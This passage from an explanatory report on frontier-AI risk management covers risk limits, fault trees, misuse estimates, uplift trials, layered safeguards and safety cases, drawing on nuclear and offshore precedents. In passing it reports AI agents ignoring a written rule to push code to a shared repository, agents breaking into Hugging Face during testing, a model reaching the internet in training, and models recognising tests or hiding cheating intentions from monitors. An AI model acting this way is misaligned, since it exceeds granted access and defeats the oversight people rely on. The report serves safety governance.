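- **Choose a fixed baseline:** A developer should not judge a new model only against models already on the market. If each release adds 10% to the risk of the one before, every step looks small, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times as high.

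Raman and colleagues don't want to punish developers for running sensitive tests, so they say a small improvement that a good test detects should prompt a closer look rather than an automatic halt. The verdict therefore depends heavily on what counts as "substantial", which they define only as greater than detectable. They also say that different evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict, but with a definition this loose, evaluators may disagree.

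### Using a risk limit to set a capability limit

Koessler and colleagues have a method for making such words more exact. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI model's capabilities to the harm, and looks for the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company relies mainly on it for day-to-day decisions.

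For example, an imaginary developer decides that its model may add no more than 1 in 100,000 a year to the chance of a biological attack that kills over 1,000 people. Its experts guess that 20 groups a year seriously attempt such an attack, and that each has a 1 in a million chance of success without AI. The existing risk is therefore about 1 in 50,000 a year. Under the developer's limit, the model may raise each group's chance to 1.5 in a million. The developer must then work out which test result corresponds to that increase. It might choose beginners completing, with the model's help, a laboratory step that they almost always fail with only the internet.

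If there are really 200 groups, the same limit allows each group's chance to rise by only 5%, and the developer has set its capability threshold far too high. Under this method the developer has to write down the number of groups it assumes, so a government with better intelligence can correct it, although the uncertainty remains.

Koessler and colleagues also list what a risk limit has to specify before anyone can apply it, including which events count. American rocket-launch rules once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast. They now set a limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is nearly the same total. Applying the old figure of 30 to the combined risk would make the rule about three times as strict. The limit also needs a time period, since a twelve-month limit could miss a weapon that takes three years to build. It should be in absolute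 terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

### Tiers and margins in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach but leaves out the first step, an agreed level of risk. The second draft, which Raman and colleagues quote, asked developers to state the conditions under which they would not proceed. In the final version, from July 2025, signatories commit to defining acceptance criteria for each systemic risk. These criteria are normally tiers based on what a model can do, although companies can add estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the current model has not reached, so that a company can't wait until it has a more dangerous model before deciding what to do about it.

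Signatories also add a safety margin, which must allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, abilities that improve after the assessment, and safeguards that people defeat. They go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable.

The Code does not specify how high to set the tiers or how wide to make the margin. Two companies could test equally capable models, follow every step and reach opposite decisions. An official reading their documents could at least see which tier each company chose and ask it to defend the choice.

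### The case for numerical limits

The argument for putting a number on acceptable AI risk, most of which Koessler and colleagues make, has four premises:

1. Releasing a powerful model always means accepting some risk, so a company that releases one has accepted a level of risk whether or not it wrote the level down.
2. A limit set before the tests is harder to bend than one chosen afterwards, when everyone knows the results and the launch date.
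3. Counting deaths or dollars puts different hazards on one scale, so a company can notice if it is strict about biology and careless about hacking.
4. A limit on risk doesn't dictate the safeguards, so it stays valid when better ones appear.

Developers should therefore set a numerical limit in advance and act when an estimate exceeds it. The first premise is hard to dispute. The second has a weakness, which Koessler and colleagues acknowledge. Managers who can't raise the limit may press for a lower estimate instead. One remedy is to have different people estimate each stage of an attack, so that none of them knows what answer would allow the release. The other two premises hold only if the estimates are good enough to compare, and critics doubt this most.

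Nuclear power has much better data than AI, but its risk estimates can still change a lot. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a campaign group, gives the example of Watts Bar and Sequoyah, two plants in Tennessee with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times as likely as Sequoyah to have an accident. After recalculations, it was only twice as likely. If a risk limit fell between two such estimates, the recalculation alone would decide whether a plant could run. An AI company's estimate of 1 in 100,000 would deserve even less trust, and its precision could lead a board to mistake it for a measurement.

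For some risks, experts have no agreed probability to revise. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 goals because there was no basis for measuring the risk, although it intended to keep that risk very low. Deliberate misuse is among the main concerns in AI, but the numbers in the nuclear goals, which some people cite as a model for AI, exclude attacks. Where the methods for estimating likelihood in the next section fail, the better precedent is probably the FAA's approach to escape slides, which requires specific features and tests instead of a probability.

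Consent is a separate problem that better data would not solve. HSE's limit is ten times stricter for the public than for workers because the risk is imposed on the public. Workers at least know about the danger, and can ask for better protection or leave. AI companies sell their services worldwide, so the people exposed include many who have never used the product and whose governments had no say. Raman and colleagues add that damage a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic in a poorer one. A worldwide average would hide this difference. Regulators can partly allow for it by setting stricter limits for vulnerable groups, as American rules for oil and gas facilities do near schools and hospitals.

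Other critics worry that a strict limit would forgo benefits. A delayed model could have helped somebody find a drug, and HSE points out that electricity kills people every year but saves many more. Koessler and colleagues would allow a higher limit where the benefits are greater. They describe how maritime regulators used aviation to work out an acceptable ratio of risk to benefit, measuring benefit by company revenue. This would work badly for AI, because revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific discovery. The NRC could compare nuclear plants with coal plants that produced the same electricity, but there is nothing obvious to compare AI with.

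Raman and colleagues hold that no benefit would justify running an intolerable risk, though they would weigh benefits against risks at lower levels. HSE's framework is similar but allows an activity with intolerable risk to continue for exceptional reasons. An absolute rule is easier to defend for a clear and present danger than for a remote one. Taken literally, it would forbid even a one-in-a-trillion chance of catastrophe. No useful technology could rule that out, so in practice someone still has to choose how small a chance is acceptable.

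These objections count heavily against a rule that stops a release whenever one estimate crosses a threshold, but less against the more modest use that Koessler and colleagues recommend for now, in which risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. A company whose estimate crossed a threshold could be required to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests with outside evaluators. If the estimate was wrong, the company would lose some weeks of work.

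### Who should set the limit

At the moment, AI companies mostly set their own limits. They know their models best, but they profit from releasing them. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds now but consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define them. Raman and colleagues agree that companies should not decide alone. They cite a survey of AI experts in which between 51% and 78% wanted third parties to set the thresholds.

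Experience in older industries suggests that legitimacy depends as much on the process as on the institution. The NRC invited public-interest groups, universities and the industry to its workshops, then changed its proposal after public comment. HSE could cite a real place whose risks ministers had publicly accepted. No legislature has held a comparable debate about how many deaths, at what likelihood, would be acceptable in exchange for a more capable AI model.

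A regulator would have trouble setting capability thresholds by itself, because they depend on technical details that change with each model. But companies lack the intelligence about terrorists and criminals that governments hold. It would be sensible for public bodies to decide how much harm is tolerable and for developers to propose matching capability thresholds and show their calculations. The regulator would need enough expertise to check the calculations, since a company that picks its own assumptions can meet almost any limit.

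Even then, a national regulator would be setting limits for people in other countries. The residents of Canvey Island had a Member of Parliament who could object on their behalf, but someone in Nairobi whose bank depends on an American model has no representative in Washington.

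## Estimating likelihood without an accident record

A limit such as 1 in 100,000 a year helps only if somebody can estimate which side of it a risk falls on. A motor insurer can count last year's crashes, but nobody has a count of catastrophes caused by AI models, and related events have been far too small to stand in for them. For example, a report from July 2026, listed on the page GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, considers a cyberattack that blacks out about 100 million Americans for roughly a week. That is around 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a power grid has caused. (GovAI is the Centre for the Governance of AI.)

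Engineers had the same problem with nuclear reactors. They addressed it with probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts break an accident nobody has seen into smaller events that people have seen or can at least judge. They estimate how likely each event is and combine the estimates.

### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. For the hospital tool that drafts discharge letters, the event could be a letter with a dangerous dose leaving the hospital. That happens only if the draft contains a wrong dose, the automatic check misses it, and the doctor signs without noticing. Engineers connect such causes with an "AND gate" and multiply their probabilities.

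The wrong dose can come from an error in the patient's record or from the model misreading a correct record. Either is enough, so an "OR gate" connects them. Here the analyst adds the probabilities and subtracts the small chance that both happen at once. With invented numbers, the calculation goes like this:

1. The record is wrong for 1 letter in 1,000 and the model misreads 2 in 1,000, so about 3 drafts in 1,000 contain a wrong dose.
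2. The automatic check misses 1 in 10 of those.
3. The doctor misses 1 in 5 of the errors that get past the check.
4. The result is 0.003 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.00006, or 6 letters in 100,000. A hospital that sends 50,000 letters a year should expect about three dangerous ones.

An event tree starts from the same event and works forwards to the consequences, branching wherever more than one outcome is possible. If the pharmacist catches two of the three dangerous letters, one patient a year takes a wrong dose. If one in ten such patients suffers serious harm, the hospital should expect one serious injury a decade.

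Hospital staff can make this estimate without ever having seen such an injury. For example, they can plant errors in test letters and count how many the check catches. But each probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps. The doctor's 1 in 5 applies only to errors the check has missed, which may be subtler than most.

### What happened when nuclear power tried it

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead a study of how likely serious reactor accidents were. His team used event trees to lay out possible accidents at two plants, and fault trees to estimate how often pumps, valves and power supplies would fail. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the results in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*. The team estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. According to the summary, 100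 reactors had about a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing an accident that killed 1,000 people, the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many.

The NRC then appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in 1978. The group approved of fault trees and event trees and wanted regulators to use them more, but it concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures. It could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

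The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. A valve stuck open, coolant leaked, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling water. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, whereas Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. So the study was a good guide to which accidents to worry about, even though its estimate of the overall probability was unreliable.

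After that, the NRC gradually brought the method back. In 1988 it asked operators to look for weaknesses specific to each plant, and in 1995 it adopted a policy of using probabilistic assessment more widely to supplement its engineering rules.

### A misuse estimate with four factors

The same arithmetic works for deliberate misuse of an AI model. Suppose people try to use a model for a mass attack 100 times a year. They get past the safeguards in 10% of attempts and complete the later steps in 1% of those, and 10% of the completed attacks cause mass harm. Multiplying the four numbers gives 0.01 events a year, or one a century.

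All four numbers are invented, and a real analyst's guesses might not be much better. The table shows what happens if each one is wrong by a factor of three.

| Factor | All too high | Central guess | All too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 33 | 100 | 300 |
| Share that get past safeguards | 3.3% | 10% | 30% |
| Share of those that complete the later steps | 0.33% | 1% | 3% |
| Share of those that cause mass harm | 3.3% | 10% | 30% |
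| **Events a year** | **about 0.0001** | **0.01** | **about 0.8** |

The estimates range from one such event in about 8,000 years to a better than even chance of at least one in any given year. A threefold error in either direction is modest for something nobody has measured, but four such errors combined make the top of the range more than 6,000 times the bottom.

The extremes occur only if all four errors are in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, some will cancel out. Suppose the analyst is 90% sure that each guess is within a factor of three, with errors spread evenly in both directions on a logarithmic scale. The 90% range for the answer is then a factor of nine either way, from about 0.001 to 0.09, instead of a factor of 81. But the errors may well be related. An analyst who underestimates how determined attackers are will probably set both the number of attempts and the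 rate at which they get past safeguards too low.

An estimate this uncertain cannot show that a model is safe enough to release. The British criterion for accidents that kill 50 or more people is a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year. The low end of the estimate would meet that limit, but the central guess would be 50 times the limit.

Comparisons within the estimate are more reliable. If a better safeguard cuts the share of attempts that get through from 10% to 2%, the risk falls by four-fifths wherever the true value lies in the range, provided the other factors stay the same. The breakdown also shows which guesses testers could replace with measurements, such as how often people get past the safeguards.

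### Adapting the method to AI

Like FMEA, probabilistic risk assessment is hard to apply to a neural network because the network has no separate parts with known failure rates. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) compare assessing a network to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. They therefore divide the path from the model to the harm into steps instead. In their simplest example, the assessor multiplies the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse leads to harm.

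Assessors build these paths in both directions. They start from the model's knowledge, capabilities and access, and ask what could follow. They also start from a harm, such as a long power cut, and ask what would have to come before it. If testers have bypassed a filter in 30% of their attempts, that figure is partial evidence for one step in a path.

Wisakanto and colleagues ask for broad bands instead of exact probabilities. They use nine likelihood bands, from more than 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion, and six severity bands. A table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. Team members make their estimates separately, then compare their reasoning where the estimates differ widely. The team records the highest estimate that is still defensible after this discussion, and the overall result is the highest risk level found, not an average. Using the highest values guards against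 underestimating a risk but makes the result deliberately pessimistic, so a board should not read it as a best guess.

The supporting tool was an early spreadsheet that only began user testing in 2025. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can properly validate estimates for events that have never happened, and that another team might not reproduce the estimates exactly. A thorough assessment also takes a lot of expert time and requires details that companies may not share.

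The non-profit SaferAI modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). For each kind, it estimated the expected annual loss in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per successful attack.

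They first estimated each factor for attackers who use little or no AI. They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty on two public benchmarks. To combine the uncertainties, they used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a value for each factor from its plausible range and multiplies the values. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the overall estimate is.

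The estimates had to come from experts, so Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, nine of whom agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller firms, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different experts, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

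In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in autumn 2025 raised the expected loss. In the other two, the loss appeared to fall, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and so cut off the high values. In the ransomware scenario, which people also estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The two sets of estimates could differ by more than a factor of ten on the total increase in risk. The figures for the other eight scenarios may therefore be much too low.

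Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They assume in their models that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, and they leave out any improvement in defences. A developer would have to account for restricted access and better defences before using these models to estimate the risk of releasing an AI with working safeguards.

Another approach is to ask experts how much one new capability would change their forecast. In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, John Halstead and Luca Righetti asked about AI that could help attackers build data-destroying worms, programs that spread between computers by themselves. The experts' median estimate of the chance of at least one $10 billion attack in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed this capability was widely available. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which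 safeguards would help most. But the capability was specific enough for a company to test whether its model had it.

### What 272 experts believed

The largest recent exercise, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), was an MIT-led survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on AI risk as a whole. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

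The survey covered 24 categories of risk. For each category in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no further AI safeguards, and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to rights or democracy. The table shows the average probability of catastrophe for four of the highest-rated risks.

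| Risk | No further safeguards | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without further safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks came out at 10% or more. With pragmatic measures, five did, and none fell below 5%.

Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how far the average might move with a different sample of similar experts. A narrow interval therefore does not rule out that the whole field is too worried or too relaxed.

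The figures may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and respondents rated only the risks they work on. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a far worse catastrophe, such as one that kills 800 million people.

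The definition of catastrophe also combines very different events. A loss of $100 billion is far more likely than a million deaths, and an expert could have had either in mind. The categories overlap too, so adding their probabilities would count some disasters twice. A government could reasonably use the survey to decide which risks to investigate, but a developer could not use it to work out the risk from its next model.

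### Measuring how much a model helps

Researchers can measure some factors in a misuse estimate instead of asking for opinions. An uplift study compares people who have an AI model with similar people who have only their usual resources, such as the internet. If 20 out of 100 succeed at a task without the model and 30 out of 100 succeed with it, the uplift is 10 percentage points, and people with the model are 1.5 times as likely to succeed. Researchers assign people to the groups at random so one group is unlikely to be much more skilled than the other.

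Testing the model alone is cheaper but can mislead. Leading models already beat experts on written biology tests, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) points out that such tests miss the hands-on skill that laboratory work requires. They also don't show whether a beginner can get good answers out of a model and apply them. *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST's draft guidance also describes automated benchmarks as less effective when a person is part of the process being tested.

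Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind, with 153 novices in a real laboratory. They registered their analysis plan before they knew which group each participant had been in, so they could not choose a method to suit the results. Of the participants with AI models, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant.

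Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, too few to reveal a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of individual tasks and estimated that the model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The model may therefore have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. Small effects can also compound. If a project required four tasks in a row and the model made success at each 1.4 times as likely, the chance of completing all four would be 3.8 times as high.

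The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is weaker evidence about later models. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) noted that several developers' own evaluations no longer ruled out a "high" risk of biological misuse. Trials with people take months to run and analyse, so developers may have replaced the model before the results appear. Some trials are not feasible. Murray and colleagues note, for example, that researchers cannot ask a state's best hackers to attack real espionage targets with and without AI.

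Researchers also lack an agreed method for evaluating uplift. Two trials of the same model could reach different results because one gave the comparison group an older AI model and the other gave it only a search engine, or because one lasted a day and the other two months. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on its November 2026 draft about evaluating uplift. Until it publishes a final version, anyone comparing two companies' results has to check these choices for each trial.

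### Where the estimates can go wrong

When failures depend on each other, multiplying averages can give the wrong answer even if every average is correct. Suppose that 10 of the 100 yearly attempts come from skilled people, who get past the safeguards 55% of the time and can complete the later steps 10% of the time. The other 90 come from amateurs, who get past the safeguards 5% of the time and can never complete the later steps. The averages are still 10% and 1%, but most of those who get past the safeguards are now skilled people, the only ones who can finish. The true answer is 0.055 events a year, more than five times the original estimate.

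A shared cause can be worse, as with the ten hospitals that relied on one model. In 2011 a single tsunami knocked out most of the backup generators at Fukushima, and three reactor cores melted. Similarly, if someone posts a reliable way around a model's safeguards on a forum, the share of attempts that succeed could jump from 10% to nearly 100% in a day. Analysts can add shared causes to a fault tree only if they think of them.

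Unlike a valve in a plant, an attacker adapts and looks for the weakest point. If a new safeguard cuts the success rate from 10% to 2%, attackers may try five times as often, which would cancel the benefit. They may also switch to another company's model, which lowers the first company's estimate without making anyone safer. Estimating what a determined attacker could achieve, as well as what the average one does, helps but requires even more guesswork.

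**Models that change or recognise tests.** A reactor assessment stays roughly valid until somebody alters the plant, but a developer may update an AI model every few months, and users can sometimes train it further. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that even for an unchanged model, tests give only a lower bound on its abilities, because testers may have failed to draw them out fully.

Tests that find no failures can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If 1,000 independent tests produce no failures, we can have 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000. This holds only if the tests resemble real use. If a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently, the results don't establish this limit, however many tests are run.

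**Expert error.** In Murray and colleagues' exercise, one specialist apparently overlooked the starting value and gave a figure three times lower, which implied that AI would make attackers less effective. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Some experts whose estimates were far from the group's were no less confident than the rest. Asking more experts reduces the effect of individual slips, but not of a mistaken belief shared by the whole field.

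### What rough numbers are still good for

Defenders of these methods accept most of these problems. They reply that companies will anyway have to decide whether to release models, and that without numbers they will base those decisions on guesses that nobody can examine. Wisakanto and colleagues would accept a mediocre answer in order to address the right question. They argue that a risk can deserve attention even if its probability is uncertain by several orders of magnitude, because the possible harm is so large.

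Rough numbers can rank risks if the gaps between them are larger than the likely errors. Estimates of 0.01 and 0.02 events a year are too close to rank two hazards, and so are the 21.5% and 21.0% that the experts gave two risks. A thousandfold gap would usually be large enough. Some errors also cancel out in a comparison. If two estimates assume 100 attempts a year and the real figure is 300, both are too low by the same factor and their order stays the same.

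Numbers also help people find where they disagree. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 0.001 events a year and another at 0.1. If they only called it "low" and "high", they could argue indefinitely. If they wrote down the factors behind their estimates, they might find that they disagree only about the number of attempts, which one put at 10 a year and the other at 1,000. They could then ask a police force or an intelligence agency about that number. Murray and colleagues give this as a main reason for publishing figures that they don't want anyone to rely on yet.

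The nuclear experience supports this limited use, because the *Reactor Safety Study* identified real weaknesses even though its totals were unreliable. An AI developer could likewise use an estimate to choose between safeguards and decide what to test next. If it gives its board a figure of 0.01 events a year, it should also give the range and the assumption that affects the answer most. A board that sees only the central figure may approve a release it would have delayed if it had known the figure could be 0.8.

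## Safeguards, safety cases and the decision to proceed

Once an organisation has compared a risk with its limit, it can avoid, reduce, transfer or accept the risk. Risk managers call these options treatments. The hospital whose AI tool drafts discharge letters could use all four. It could avoid one risk by keeping the tool off the cancer ward, reduce another by having software reject any dose above the safe maximum, transfer part of the cost of lawsuits to an insurer, and accept that some letters will be clumsily worded.

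A developer has fewer good options for handling a catastrophic risk than an ordinary one. Transferring the risk through insurance or contracts does little, because it changes who pays but not how many people die. The developer can avoid the risk by not training or releasing a model, but this protects the public less if a competitor releases something similar a month later. The developer can also accept small risks, provided that someone with the authority to accept them does so knowingly. Developers therefore put most of their effort into reducing risk.

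### Stronger and weaker controls

Workplace-safety specialists rank ways of reducing risk in a hierarchy of controls, from the strongest, which remove the danger, to the weakest, which depend on people behaving well every time. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health teaches a version with five levels. The table applies it to a workshop that cleans metal with a toxic solvent, then gives a rough AI equivalent.

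| Control | In the workshop | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop cleaning the parts | Don't train the model |
| Substitution | Switch to soapy water | Use a narrower model that lacks the dangerous ability |
| Engineering controls | Enclose the bath and fit an extractor fan | Software that blocks an action whatever the model or user intends |
| Administrative controls | Train staff and limit their hours at the bath | Usage policies, written instructions to the model, human approval |
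| Protective equipment | Masks and gloves | Defences for people the model might harm, such as security updates |

*Same Song, New Ticker*, from techtrenches.dev, gives a small example of the gap between engineering and administrative controls. A programmer who works with coding agents every day describes one that ignored a rule written in capital letters and twice sent code to a shared repository. The programmer concluded that "rules are requests and hooks in code are laws". A hook is code that runs automatically and can block an action.

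The top levels of the hierarchy are harder to apply to AI than to solvents. Soapy water can replace a toxic solvent for cleaning metal, but a model that finds software flaws for a company to repair can find the same flaws for an attacker. Removing the dangerous ability often removes the useful one, so developers rely heavily on the lower levels and try to compensate by using several controls at once.

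### Layers that fail together

Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. Suppose that three safeguards each miss 1 dangerous action in 10. If their failures are independent, all three miss only 1 in 1,000. But if 1 dangerous action in 100 exploits a weakness they share and gets past all of them, the combined failure rate rises to about 11 in 1,000. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness reduces the rate only to about 10 in 1,000, while adding an independent one reduces it to about 1 in 1,000.

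The oil platform Piper Alpha, in the British North Sea, had many layers of protection on 6 July 1988. The day shift had removed a safety valve from a pump and covered the opening with a temporary plate. The night shift didn't know this and started the pump. Gas escaped and exploded, wrecking the control room and breaking through walls designed to resist fire but not blasts. Fire pumps that could have started automatically were on manual control to protect divers, and nobody could reach them. The disaster killed 167 people.

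AI safeguards can also share a weakness. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that monitoring works better when a model writes out its reasoning, including any intention to cheat. If training taught a model to leave out such intentions, pre-release behavioural tests and later monitoring could both look reassuring for that reason. A monitor built from the same model might share its blind spots too.

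Safeguards of different kinds are less likely to fail together. In September 2026, a configuration error let an OpenAI model in training reach the internet, but monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

A layer also has to be switched on, so counting the layers on a diagram can overstate the protection in place. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of the classifiers that screen for dangerous chemical and biological requests. The gap had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and a count made during that time would have included one layer too many.

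### What became of the Berkeley advice

In 2022, Barrett and colleagues listed examples of safeguards that their proposed profile could include for the most capable general-purpose models. By late 2026, developers had adopted some of these safeguards, dropped some and gone beyond others.

**Staged release** has lasted best. A developer gives a model to a few users first, or keeps it on its own servers, so that it can watch for misuse and withdraw access. OpenAI had already done both, with GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2026 Anthropic initially gave its Claude Mythos model only to cybersecurity firms, so they could repair important software before attackers had the same help, as the blogger thezvi describes in *Claude Mythos*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had models of this class in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger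 safeguards against cyberattacks. In a reply that thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei estimated that Anthropic probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead by waiting.

**Least privilege** means giving a system only the access its task requires and denying the rest by default. The hospital's tool could read one patient's record but not search the others. OpenAI now restricts models this way during training. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that a model can have wider access to the internet, internal messages and company code once employees start using it for practical work. Barrett and colleagues also suggested giving systems no more *ability* than they need. The leading developers have not done this, and general-purpose models sell because they can do things their buyers haven't thought of yet.

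**Limits on live web access** drew renewed support after an accident. Barrett and colleagues had advised against open-ended learning on the live web and suggested blocking models from submitting forms. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI then paused some work in which models could run code or reach the internet, and by November it had concluded that the responsible course was to train frontier models without live internet access. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access after incidents of its own.

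The 2022 advice on **shutdown mechanisms** was to consider off-switches for whole data centres, before deployment or even before training, by analogy with the emergency stop on an industrial robot. OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on each research team to build its own switch. But those 35 seconds start only once the order is given. In the September incident, 18 minutes passed before a person began looking at the alert, so cutting the 35 seconds to 5 would have made almost no difference.

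**The threefold rule** is the outdated part. Barrett and colleagues suggested that developers increase the computing power used for training in steps of no more than about threefold, and test the model after each step. A developer planning to use 100 times as much computing power as before would need five steps, with four intermediate models to test. The testers might then notice a dangerous ability while it was still weak.

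This works if ability rises roughly in step with computing power. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's researchers using AI as an assistant. Each threefold step in compute may therefore now bring nearly twice as much new ability as it did, in which case a developer that followed the rule exactly would test too rarely. OpenAI instead ties its reviews to what a model can do and how much access it will have.

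### What goes into a safety case

A safety case is an attempt to show that a system is safe enough, which a list of safeguards does not do. The developer makes a claim about a stated use in a stated setting, argues for it, and backs each step with evidence. The table sketches a short safety case for an imaginary model.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | For 90 days, 300 vetted companies can use version 5 without pushing the risk of a regional blackout above the limit that the board set in January |
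| Conditions | The model stays on the developer's servers, customers cannot retrain it, and monitoring is always on |
| Argument | The model gives attackers little help with the hardest steps; if somebody tries anyway, monitoring catches them in time to close the account |
| Evidence | Four weeks of tests by outside specialists; a trial comparing people with and without the model; 500 staged misuse attempts, of which monitoring caught 480 |
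| Evidence against | One tester got past the safeguards on day 19; the model may have recognised some of the tests |
| Expiry | A new version, a wider group of customers, or an hour without monitoring |

A safety case differs from a folder of test results because it includes an argument. Catching 480 of 500 attempts means missing 4% of them. If every attempt has that same chance of going unnoticed, an attacker who can keep opening new accounts will need 25 attempts on average to get one through. The result supports the claim only if the vetting also stops people from coming back under another name, and the table contains no evidence about that. A reviewer can find this gap because the developer had to write down how the number was supposed to support the conclusion.

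A safety case holds only under the conditions it assumes. If it assumes that customers cannot retrain the model, and a salesperson later lets one customer do so, the case no longer covers that customer, even if nothing has gone wrong.

Tests of a model's behaviour are hard to interpret because models increasingly notice when they are being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often speculated about being tested respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in use. Such a test may therefore be good enough to show which of two models behaves better, but not to estimate how often either will misbehave.

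### From Piper Alpha to the Nimrod

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry into Piper Alpha, and his 1990 report recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case. Britain already required safety reports from some chemical plants on land. Under the older offshore rules, inspectors largely checked whether a platform had the prescribed equipment. Cullen wanted the operator to demonstrate that it had identified and controlled its own major hazards. Regulations in 1992 put this into law, and a platform could not operate until HSE, the workplace-safety regulator, had accepted its safety case.

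A safety case can also fail badly. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, probably because fuel had reached a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the aircraft not long before. The Nimrod Review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, reported in 2009 that the case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. More than 40% of the hazards were still marked "open" when BAE Systems handed the work over.

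Haddon-Cave traced much of this to an assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. People who already believed it was safe treated the safety case as paperwork. He recommended shorter cases that the people operating the equipment would help write and could use.

An AI company could easily make the same mistake. Millions of people may have used the previous model without a catastrophe, the launch date may already be set, and the team writing the safety case may work in the same office as the team that built the model. Making the report longer does not prevent the mistake. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has 186 pages, and few of the people whose decisions it should inform will have time to check them all.

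### OpenAI's staged review

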